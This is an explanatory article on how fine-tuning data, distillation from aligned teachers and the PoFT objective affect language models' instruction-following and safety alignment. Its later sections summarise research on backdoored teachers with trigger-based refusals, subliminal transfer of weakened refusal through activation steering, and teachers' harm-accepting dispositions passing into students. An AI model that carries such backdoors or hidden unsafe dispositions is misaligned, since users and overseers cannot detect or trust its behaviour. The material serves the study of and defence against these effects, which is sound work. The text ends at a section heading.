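# Fine-tuning on an aligned model's outputs or on the model's own: how training responses affect the alignment a model keeps

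## Training responses, their sources and two meanings of alignment

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on pairs of prompts and responses. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each response more probable given its prompt. Developers use SFT to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and later to adapt the assistant to new tasks. The responses can come from people, another model, or the model being trained. Responses from different sources can all be correct and still change the model differently. Some of these changes affect behaviour the model learned in earlier training, such as refusing dangerous requests.

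### From text prediction to an assistant

A pretrained model, or base model, has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3, its 2020 model, could produce untruthful or toxic text partly because it was trained to predict Internet text rather than to safely do what a user asks. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

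Instruction tuning closes much of that gap. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers. The SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts. The team then used the contractors' rankings of model outputs for reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time.

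Safety training adds harmful requests paired with refusals or other safe answers. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, mixed 100 to 2,000 such examples into 20,000 general instructions. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the data, made Meta's LLaMA substantially safer with no significant loss on standard benchmarks.

### The SFT loss, worked through

The loss is the quantity that training pushes down. Call the model in training the target model, and write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives to a whole response $y$ after a prompt $x$. The model produces that probability one token at a time, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it, and the product over all $T$ tokens is the probability of the response. Fan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the loss as the negative log-probability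 divided by length:

$$L = -\frac{\log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{T} = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T}{T}$$

where $p_t$, short for $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, is the probability of token number $t$ given the prompt and the earlier tokens, $y_{<t}$.

If a response has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, their natural logarithms are about −0.69 and −2.30. The average log-probability is then about −1.50, and the loss is 1.50. Raising $e$ to the power −1.50 gives about 0.22, the geometric mean of the two probabilities. The reciprocal, about 4.5, is the perplexity. It means that the model is about as uncertain per token as if it were choosing among four or five equally likely options.

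If training raises the probability of the improbable token from 0.1 to 0.4, perplexity falls to about 2.2. The same increase of 0.3 for the other token, from 0.5 to 0.8, would lower it only to about 3.5. Improbable tokens therefore account for most of the loss and change the weights most, whether they are improbable because they carry a new fact or because whoever wrote the response words things differently from the model. The formula also has no term for what the model could do before training.

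Dividing by length has a practical use as well. Different models cut the same text into different numbers of tokens, and an average per token lets Fan and colleagues compare their scores. They call the average log-probability a preference score and build on it PoFT, an objective that uses aligned models to weight the training data. (Not everyone divides: *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the SFT objective as a plain sum over tokens.)

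Perplexity can also measure how familiar one model's outputs are to another model. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) use the original model, frozen before fine-tuning, to compute the perplexity of the fine-tuned model's replies to safety prompts. Low perplexity means that the replies are predictable to the original model.

### Who writes the responses

Human demonstrations are slow and costly to collect, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes growing interest in AI-generated data for that reason. This data often comes from an aligned LLM, a separate model that has already learned to follow instructions and usually to refuse harmful requests. A model whose outputs or token probabilities are used to train another model is called a teacher. For their safety examples, Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer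 2,000 hostile questions and reviewed the answers by hand. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, training on a fixed set of teacher outputs is still the dominant way to pass skills from large models to small ones.

The remaining source of training responses is the target model itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) collects responses from a frozen copy of the initial model and trains on those that a separate safety classifier accepts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar practice in building a new system, whose developers often used answers from the model's own earlier checkpoints (saved versions), especially where a response should draw on the model's own knowledge.

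Here is one harmless prompt, "How can I kill weeds?", with an invented answer from each source.

| Source | Invented response |
|---|---|
| A person | Pull them after rain, roots and all. Boiling water for the cracks in the path. |
| An aligned LLM | Great question! There are several effective ways to control weeds: 1. Hand-pulling. 2. Mulching. 3. Herbicides. Always follow the label instructions! |
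| The target model | You can kill weeds by pulling them up or by using a weed killer. Mulch helps to stop new weeds from growing. |

A target model that can write the answer in the bottom row already has the information about pulling and mulch. If it trains on the aligned LLM's answer, much of the loss may come from the cheerful greeting and the numbered list, and the weights will move towards producing those. Training on the gardener's answer would instead move them towards clipped sentences.

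Authorship alone tells us less about a response than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues warn that a response is not natural merely because the target model generated it. Researchers often use a special instruction to elicit self-generated responses, and may then leave out that instruction when they train on them. A model told to analyse why a request is harmful can produce text that it would rarely write in answer to the request alone.

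### On-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, a model that generates responses is called a "policy". On-policy data are responses sampled during training from the target model in its current state, and all other data are off-policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classifies even replayed outputs from earlier versions of the same model as off-policy. Most self-generated SFT data are therefore off-policy too, because a frozen copy of the model generated them before training changed the target model's weights.

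It is better to think of degrees. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compare four arrangements:

- SFT on responses from a separate, larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct;
- SFT on responses from the initial model, which they call Self-SFT;
- SFT on responses that the target model writes afresh at the start of each epoch (a round of training on the data);
- RL, with new responses at every step.

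Off-policy data can show a model behaviour that it would not yet produce reliably on its own, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* points out, while on-policy data train it in the situations that its own output creates. But according to *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation*, a student trained on a teacher's fixed answers may begin its own response in a way that is rare in the teacher's data, after which its behaviour becomes unreliable.

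### KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and its value generally changes when $P$ and $Q$ swap places. Imagine a prompt with two possible outcomes, refusal and answer. The original model refuses with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1; after fine-tuning, each has probability 0.5. Then

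$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{original}) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{tuned}) = 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

The figure for $\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{original})$ is larger because it gives a weight of one half to answering, which the original model rarely did.

That example measures drift, the distance between a model before and after training. The SFT loss also contains a KL divergence, which is easy to confuse with drift. As Chen and colleagues set out, the expected loss over whole responses, without dividing by length, equals the KL divergence from the source of the responses to the target model plus the source's entropy, or randomness. Suppose a source refuses half the time and the target model refuses with probability 0.9. The expected loss is 1.20, made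 up of 0.69 of entropy and 0.51 of KL divergence. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the expected loss only by moving the model towards the source. This direction of KL divergence is usually called forward KL, and Chen and colleagues associate RL with the opposite direction, reverse KL.

If a model is fine-tuned on its own responses, sampled without any filter or extra instruction, the KL divergence starts at zero and on average there is nothing to learn. Self-SFT changes the model because researchers select which responses to train on. Chen and colleagues keep only the initial model's correct responses, and *ThinkSafe* keeps the safe ones.

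### Two things called alignment

Fan and colleagues define alignment as giving a pretrained model the ability to follow instructions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) also contrasts base models with aligned ones, but tests alignment by counting harmful answers. Ouyang and colleagues meant the word to cover both following instructions and avoiding harm, since they wanted models to be helpful, honest and harmless. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) separates "general alignment" from "safety alignment", and readers need some such distinction to understand the literature on fine-tuning.

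Instruction-following alignment is the ability to answer requests helpfully and in the form asked for. Safety alignment is the tendency to refuse harmful requests, or handle them safely, without refusing harmless ones. An "aligned LLM" in one paper may therefore be a model that was never trained to refuse anything. Improving one kind of alignment can also weaken the other. Bianchi and colleagues argue that a model tuned to follow instructions without regard to safety becomes easier to misuse as it gets better at following them, and OpenAI acknowledged the same risk for InstructGPT in 2022.

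### How researchers measure each kind

Researchers mainly measure instruction following by benchmark accuracy and judged win rate. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a fixed test, such as one of arithmetic or general knowledge. A judged win rate is the share of prompts on which a human or model judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Fan and colleagues use AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. They also report results on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 judges answers to 80 multi-turn questions. None of their tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, so their results don't show whether it keeps its safety alignment.

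The basic safety measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* computes it on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as judge. Zhang and colleagues score each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful) and count a score of 3 or more as harmful. Bianchi and colleagues trained their own model to score harm from 0 to 4, but found that it often scored helpfulness as harm because its training data contained only hostile questions. Rates from different papers are not on a common scale, so comparisons are reliable only between models in the same paper, scored by the same judge.

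A model that refuses every prompt would have a perfect harmful-response rate, but it would also be useless, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) observe in *XSTest*. Their test has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous ("What's the best way to gut a fish?") and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Three annotators sorted the responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, where a model refuses and then answers anyway.

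Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6% under its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Without the system prompt, those figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. Some apparently trained behavior can therefore come from text that an operator may delete, so a fair comparison before and after fine-tuning has to use the same system prompt. Mistral's 7B model refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones. Newer tests of this kind, such as the 580 prompts of *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), also pair safe and unsafe requests.

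### What a good training response would have to do

All this is measured before and after SFT because safety alignment can be lost unintentionally. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports some loss even from harmless, commonly used datasets. Researchers call the loss of an earlier ability or disposition "forgetting". The question is which training responses teach the new behaviour with the least loss of existing alignment.

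Chen and colleagues define gain as the rise in accuracy on the task being taught and drop as the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety datasets. Because drop is an average, a model that keeps its mathematical ability but loses some of its refusals can have the same drop as one that does the reverse. The safety results therefore need to be read separately, with harmful answers and false refusals side by side.

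## What a model takes over from an aligned model's outputs

In imitation training, developers send prompts to an aligned LLM, record its answers, and fine-tune the target model on the pairs with the ordinary SFT loss. They need only the aligned model's text, so anyone with access to a commercial chatbot can try to copy it. Imitation is one form of distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's text or token probabilities.

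The loss only makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's words after the prompts in the data. Developers often hope that the student will also learn the teacher's alignment along with its abilities, but that depends on how it generalises to other prompts, which researchers can find out only by experiment.

### The first imitation models

Training models to imitate other models became popular in 2023. A team at Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA to imitate an OpenAI model, and the developers of Vicuna, a similar chatbot, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the technology industry concluded that open models would soon match closed ones.

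In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that belief by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The main dataset held about 50,000 conversations users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They judged roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

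Benchmark results were very different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The 7B model fell from 17 to 10. Adding more conversations did not help, but training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test raised the 13B model's score to 27 and the 7B model's to 22.

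The crowd workers had been judging style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second sample from ChatGPT matched the first 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the original LLaMA to 98% for the imitation model. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained a point about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the imitation model's was wrong throughout.

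The SFT loss may explain this. A habit such as opening with an overview recurs in thousands of training responses, each pushing the weights the same way, while a particular fact may occur once. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that light fine-tuning mainly trains it to draw on that knowledge. If the teacher's answers go beyond what the student knows, the student may learn to guess.

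The imitation models did pick up one part of ChatGPT's alignment. As they trained on more data, they became less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, because they learned to decline the way ChatGPT did. But they started as raw text predictors, so they had no safety training of their own to lose.

### What has changed since 2023

Developers now use distillation to teach reasoning as well as style. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning data from its R1 model, and that the smaller Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models also rely on distillation.

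Gains on unseen questions can be large. In *Imprinting*, a study of how teacher models influence student models, Tang and Yen (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on step-by-step answers from much larger ones, keeping only the correct answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B rose from 36.5% to 54.8% on held-out science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of advanced knowledge. On the test's other subjects, none of which appeared in the training data, it rose from 38.5% to 55.3%.

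The student may have made that second gain by learning to reason in steps, or to end its answers in a form the scoring program could read, since unreadable answers counted as wrong. New facts cannot account for it. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, a student that started out stronger, improved by only two to three points. None of the three students improved significantly on GPQA Diamond, a harder science test. Imitation can now teach more than style, but the results still fit the 2023 view that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the student already had.

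### Dispositions carried by correct answers

Tang and Yen tested whether a teacher model's attitude to harm would pass to students through answers unrelated to harm. To get teachers that differed only in this attitude, they started with Qwen3-32B and had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 generate 22 first-person scenarios, each with two possible continuations. One scenario involves a clear benefit with a low but real risk, which the cautious continuation takes fully into account and the other understates. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B towards the harm-avoiding continuations and another towards the harm-accepting ones. During training, they also pushed each copy's internal activations in the opposite direction, so that the new habit had to withstand that push. They trained a control copy on neutral habits instead, such as numbering lists from one.

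They measured the result with ManagerBench, which puts a model in charge of an operation and makes it choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The unmodified teacher avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios, the harm-avoiding copy in 56.3% and the harm-accepting copy in 24.9%. The control copy avoided it in 48.6%, which was not significantly different from the unmodified teacher. None of the copies changed significantly in knowledge, instruction following or how often they complied with harmful requests.

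The unmodified, harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, drawn from a pool of 16,364. A question stayed in the data only if all four versions, including the control, had answered it correctly at least once. The training data therefore contained no harmful requests or refusals. Every student trained on correct answers to the same questions, and the datasets differed only in which teacher wrote the answers.

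Harm avoidance in the students, in percent, was as follows.

| Student | Before distillation | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |

Tang and Yen call this effect imprinting. For all three students, the harm-avoiding teacher produced the most cautious model and the harm-accepting teacher the least cautious of the distilled ones. The order stayed the same when they repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B and Granite with two more random seeds. Averaged over the seeds, the gap between the versions trained on these two teachers was 23 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 for Granite. The students took over between three fifths and three quarters of the 31-point gap between their teachers.

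None of the harm-accepting teacher's three students became significantly less harm-avoiding than it had been before distillation, and Ministral became significantly more harm-avoiding. Answers from the unmodified Qwen3-32B raised harm avoidance in every student, while the harm-accepting teacher's students showed only part of that rise or none of it. The harm-avoiding teacher's students more often gave up their objective in control scenarios where only property was at risk, so part of what they learned was general caution.

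The effect also depends on the teacher's family. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teacher, the gap shrank to about 14 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 in Ministral, and it disappeared in Granite. They did not establish why.

#### Where the signal lies

A reader could not pick out the harm-accepting answers. To find what distinguished them, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same partial response and compared their predictions for the next token. A divergence token is one that only the teacher that wrote the response predicts. These tokens made up about 2% of positions and were often ordinary words. For instance, "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's responses and in none of its occurrences in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

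Leaving these positions out of the loss cut the gap from 23.5 points to 9.5 in Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 in Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out the same number of random positions hardly reduced the gap in Qwen2.5-7B and slightly widened it in Granite. So a good part of the disposition comes from a small set of word choices, but the rest must come from elsewhere in the text.

Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the effect either. The team had each of the three untrained students rewrite the teachers' answers, then trained on the rewrites. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student was still more cautious when the answers came from the harm-avoiding teacher. The rewriter seems to have influenced the student too. Qwen2.5-7B became 10 points less harm-avoiding than before distillation when it trained on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers as rewritten by Ministral, the least harm-avoiding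 of the three untrained models.

Perhaps the most informative variant used no teacher text. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite wrote their own answers to 6,943 questions, and the teacher only supplied probabilities for the tokens in them. Training then lowered the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, which moved the student towards answers with a high probability under the teacher. Harm avoidance in Qwen2.5-7B was 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. In Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are smaller than those from teacher-written answers, but they show that a student can take on a teacher's disposition while training only on its own answers, if the teacher's probabilities determine which words are reinforced.

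#### Whether later training removes it

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Tang and Yen applied it to distilled students with a general safety dataset. In Granite, harm avoidance rose from 28.1% to 65.5% in the student of the harm-accepting teacher and from 44.7% to 72.5% in the student of the unmodified one, which narrowed the gap between them to seven points. In Qwen2.5-7B, a gap of 13 points remained. SFT on a safety dataset with matching prompts instead lowered harm avoidance to below 8% in all four students, which then complied with at least 60% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

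### Subliminal learning and the shared base model

Imprinting belongs to a wider family of effects. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work by Cloud and colleagues, who showed that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait and called this subliminal learning. In the best-known demonstration, the data were only sequences of numbers, and the student still picked up the trait after the data were filtered.

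This kind of transfer worked reliably only when the student and teacher came from the same base model. An intuitive explanation is that the teacher's weights then differ from the student's only by the change that gave the teacher the trait. If the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, even on an unrelated topic, the easiest adjustment may be a similar change to its own weights. In a student with different weights, the same adjustment may not have the same side effects.

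König and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's lost refusal reaches a student of the same model. Their teachers were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Earlier work had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the model's internal activations. To find it, the team subtracted the average activations for 165 harmless prompts from those for 148 harmful ones. They then added a multiple $\alpha$ of this vector $v$ to the activations $h$ while the teacher was writing:

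$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses refusal, so the team could weaken the teacher by degrees without retraining it. At each of five strengths, the teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4.1 then judged each model's responses to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Their attack success rate (ASR) is the harmful-response rate on this test, and the transfer ratio compares the student's increase with the teacher's:

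$$\tau = \frac{\text{ASR of student} - \text{ASR of control student}}{\text{ASR of steered teacher} - \text{ASR of unsteered teacher}}$$

A ratio of 0 means none of the damage passed to the student, and 1 means all of it did. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's rate rose from 4% to 92%, and its student reached 60%, compared with 6% for the control. The ratio is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or about 0.61.

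| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Llama teacher ASR | Llama student ASR | Qwen teacher ASR | Qwen student ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The Qwen student became less safe step by step as its teacher did. The Llama student hardly changed until its teacher had almost entirely stopped refusing harmful requests, and then it took over about a quarter to a third of the damage. König and colleagues attribute this threshold to stronger alignment in Llama 2. With only two models, that explanation is a guess, but how unsafe each teacher was doesn't fully explain the difference between the students. When the two teachers were about equally unsafe, at 94% and 92%, the Llama student answered 25% of the harmful requests and the Qwen student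 60%.

It is less clear how "subliminal" this transfer was. The prompts were harmless, and the team discarded repetitive or broken answers, but a teacher that has lost its refusals may also write harmless answers with fewer warnings and less hesitation, and students could have learned from this visible difference. The team also ran no control that steered the teacher in a random direction, so general disruption of the teacher may account for some of the effect. Steering at the strongest setting did make 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs degenerate.

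Both students were copies of their teachers, so these ratios are not evidence about students from another family. In the imprinting results, Granite and Ministral both shifted with Qwen3-32B even though their base models differ from its base model, so some kinds of transfer don't require a shared base. A shared base may matter most when the training data are as bare as lists of numbers, and less when the student trains on pages of the teacher's reasoning.

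### Broad properties and conditional refusals

Mansurov and colleagues compared two very different properties under the same conditions. Some of their teachers had extra knowledge of a benchmark, and others had a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The backdoored teachers answered normally unless the prompt contained a trigger such as the number 86465, in which case they refused with a fixed sentence of apology.

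Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B served as teachers. Each taught a copy of its original version and a smaller model from the same family. Each student trained on 3,000 examples, which were either number sequences or answers to everyday questions from the Dolly dataset. The student either trained on text sampled from the teacher, as in SFT, or learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position.

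The students picked up benchmark knowledge from the teacher's sampled text, even from number sequences. On average, their GPQA accuracy rose from 26.3% to 29.4% after training on number sequences and to 31.1% after training on Dolly answers. But any additional training can move a score by a few points, so Mansurov and colleagues also trained the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, on numbers from a teacher without benchmark training. Its GPQA accuracy rose to 28.3%, compared with 29.8% when the numbers came from the benchmark-trained teacher, a difference of three questions on the 198-question test.

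The evidence from ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, is firmer. Qwen3-0.6B started at 50% and scored 47.4% after training on the clean teacher's number sequences and 56.3% after training on the benchmark teacher's. The Gemma students' scores barely changed, though the larger student already scored 89%.

The backdoor hardly passed through sampled text. Teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts with a trigger, but students trained on their sampled text refused only 1.7% on average, slightly less than the 2.2% for models without distillation. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities refused 20.5% on average. The rate was highest with Dolly prompts and a trigger made of common words ("name", "difference", "many"), where the Gemma-4B student refused 85.5% of the time even though it had never seen an example of the backdoor.

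Sampled text contains only the token the teacher produced at each position. If no prompt contains the trigger, the teacher never refuses, and the text holds no trace of the rule. The teacher's full probabilities also cover the tokens it didn't produce, including the opening words of an apology. If the trigger is made of common words, parts of it may appear in ordinary prompts and slightly raise the probability of those opening words. Benchmark training, by contrast, appears to change the teacher's output in many places.

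This also helps explain the transfer that König and colleagues observed. Their teachers lost refusal through a change that was active in every answer, including harmless ones, whereas a backdoored teacher behaves normally on prompts without the trigger. Ordinary safety refusals lie somewhere between the two, since a model refuses only some requests, but which ones depends on their meaning rather than on a planted word. Mansurov and colleagues did not test such refusals, and they ran most of their conditions only once.

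### Distilled reasoning models

All of these experiments use teachers that researchers had altered on purpose. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead compares four distilled reasoning models that DeepSeek released, three based on Qwen and one on Llama, with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. The paper measures six aspects of trustworthiness, and distillation did not shift them all in the same direction.

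The distilled models protected private information better than the instruction-tuned ones. The researchers put personal details such as email addresses in the prompt and then asked for them. After three examples that encouraged disclosure, the instruction-tuned models leaked the details 96.5% of the time and the distilled models 49.7%. When the examples showed refusals instead, the rates were 22.4% and 5.1%. But the distilled models did worse on questions about events after their training data ended, where declining was the better response. They declined 8.2% of these questions, compared with 24.5% for the instruction-tuned models.

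Average toxicity seems almost unchanged after distillation. Kini and colleagues report a rise from 17.7% to 20.3% with neutral instructions, but their baseline includes a fifth model that has no distilled counterpart. Without that model, the average goes from 20.0% to 20.3%. This small change is the net result of large increases and decreases that nearly cancel out.

| Model pair | Toxicity, instruction-tuned | Toxicity, distilled |
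|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 11.9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 32.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 14B | 27.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama 8B | 8.1% | 19.7% |

The baselines range from 8% to 33% and the distilled models only from 16% to 23%, as we would expect if all four had taken on the manner of a common teacher, though four pairs are too few to prove it. Distillation made the Llama model worse, raising its score from 8.1% to 50.1% under instructions that encouraged toxic language.

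On harmless questions of everyday morality, which ask only for a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong", accuracy in the four pairs stayed close to 53%, while refusals rose from under 1% to 32%. The accuracy figure appears to cover only the questions that a model answered, because a model that refused all of them has no score. So the distilled models judged about as well as before when they gave a verdict.

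With neutral instructions, the average stereotyping rate rose from 4.5% to 10.5%, but nearly all of the increase came from the smallest student, which went from 16% to 39%. With general instructions to ignore content policies, stereotyping got worse in all four students. The safety score on a set of harmful requests also fell from 80% to 20%, the same kind of loss that researchers find after ordinary fine-tuning.

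These are comparisons between released models, not before-and-after tests. They assume that DeepSeek started from the same instruction-tuned models, and they measure the effect of distillation only if it did. If DeepSeek started from raw base models, a low safety score would show that the teacher's data had failed to supply refusals, not that distillation had removed any.

### Does an aligned teacher give an aligned student?

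The assumption is best supported for behaviour that the training responses display. A raw LLaMA model trained on ChatGPT's conversations learns to follow instructions, sound like ChatGPT and decline requests as ChatGPT does. A model doesn't learn a teacher's refusals in the same way when the data contain only task answers.

In the imprinting study, the unmodified Qwen3-32B complied with 29% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests. After three students were trained on its science answers, Qwen2.5-7B's compliance rate rose from 34% to 49%, while Granite's fell from 33% to 25% and Ministral's from 68% to 58%. A developer could not have predicted from the teacher's refusal rate which student would become less safe.

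A good refusal record also does not show that a teacher is safe to learn from. The harm-accepting copy of Qwen3-32B complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests and the original with 4.5%, a difference well within chance. A developer screening teachers by their refusals would have passed both, but the choice between them changed the ManagerBench scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students by 15 to 17 points. Keeping only correct answers would not have helped, because all the answers were already correct.

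Sampled text carries so little of a teacher's conditional behaviour that it gives the student some protection. A planted refusal that is never triggered during data collection will probably not transfer. But good conditional behaviour can be lost in the same way. If the prompts used to generate the training data include no dangerous requests, the data will contain no examples of the teacher refusing them. Safety examples like those of Bianchi and colleagues supply the missing refusals.

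## The PoFT objective, step by step

Preference-oriented supervised fine-tuning (PoFT) uses aligned LLMs to score existing responses, rather than to write new ones as in distillation, and the scores determine how much each response counts in training. Fan and colleagues released the method in December 2024 and published it at AAAI, an AI conference, in April 2025. They were concerned that large instruction datasets contain many poor responses, which ordinary SFT weights the same as good ones.

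### A preference between models

PoFT needs one response per prompt, as SFT does, whereas preference training usually needs two responses to the same prompt and a judgement about which is better. The preference in PoFT's name is between models. For each training response, the loss falls as the target model's preference score (its average log-probability per token) rises relative to the aligned LLMs' scores for the same response.

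The data stay fixed throughout, and neither the target model nor the aligned LLMs generate any responses. The aligned LLMs are also frozen, so a developer can compute their scores once, before training starts.

The target models in the main experiments were the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The scores came from three aligned LLMs, Zephyr-7B-sft-full, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-6B-Chat. Zephyr-7B-sft-full is Mistral-7B after SFT on about 200,000 synthetic dialogues, so "aligned" here means little more than able to follow instructions.

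Fan and colleagues assume that the aligned LLMs' probabilities indicate which responses are worth learning from. They bring that information into the loss by training the base model to outscore the aligned LLMs, even though those models are already better assistants.

### From the Bradley-Terry model to the loss

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, converts the strengths of two contestants into a probability of winning. If $i$ has strength $\lambda_i$ and $j$ has strength $\lambda_j$, then

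$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

A chess player of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three games out of four. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, the probability depends only on the difference between the two values of $r$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. It equals 0.5 when the difference is zero, approaches 1 as the difference becomes large and positive, and approaches 0 as it becomes large and negative.

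Statisticians normally know who won and use the model to estimate the strengths. Fan and colleagues instead fix the result in advance: the target model should win on every training response. Training then changes the target model's weights to make that result more probable. The scores are

$$r_\theta = \frac{1}{T_0}\log p_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad r_j = \frac{1}{T_j}\log p_j(y \mid x), \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j$$

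where $p_j$ is the probability from aligned LLM number $j$, $M$ is the number of aligned LLMs, and $T_0$ and $T_j$ are the numbers of tokens into which the target model and LLM $j$ divide the response. The PoFT loss is the negative log-probability that the target model wins:

$$L_{\text{PoFT}} = -\log \sigma(r_\theta - \bar r)$$

Suppose the target model scores a response at −1.0 and the aligned LLMs average −0.5. The target's Bradley-Terry win probability is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. If training raises the target's score to −0.4, the probability rises to 0.52 and the loss falls to 0.64.

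Averaging log-probabilities gives a single low score a lot of influence. Scores of −0.5, −0.5 and −3.5 from three aligned LLMs have a mean of −1.5, whereas averaging the probabilities and then taking the logarithm would give about −0.88. Fan and colleagues also tried using the lowest of the three scores, the highest, and each LLM's score on its own.

### What dividing by length does

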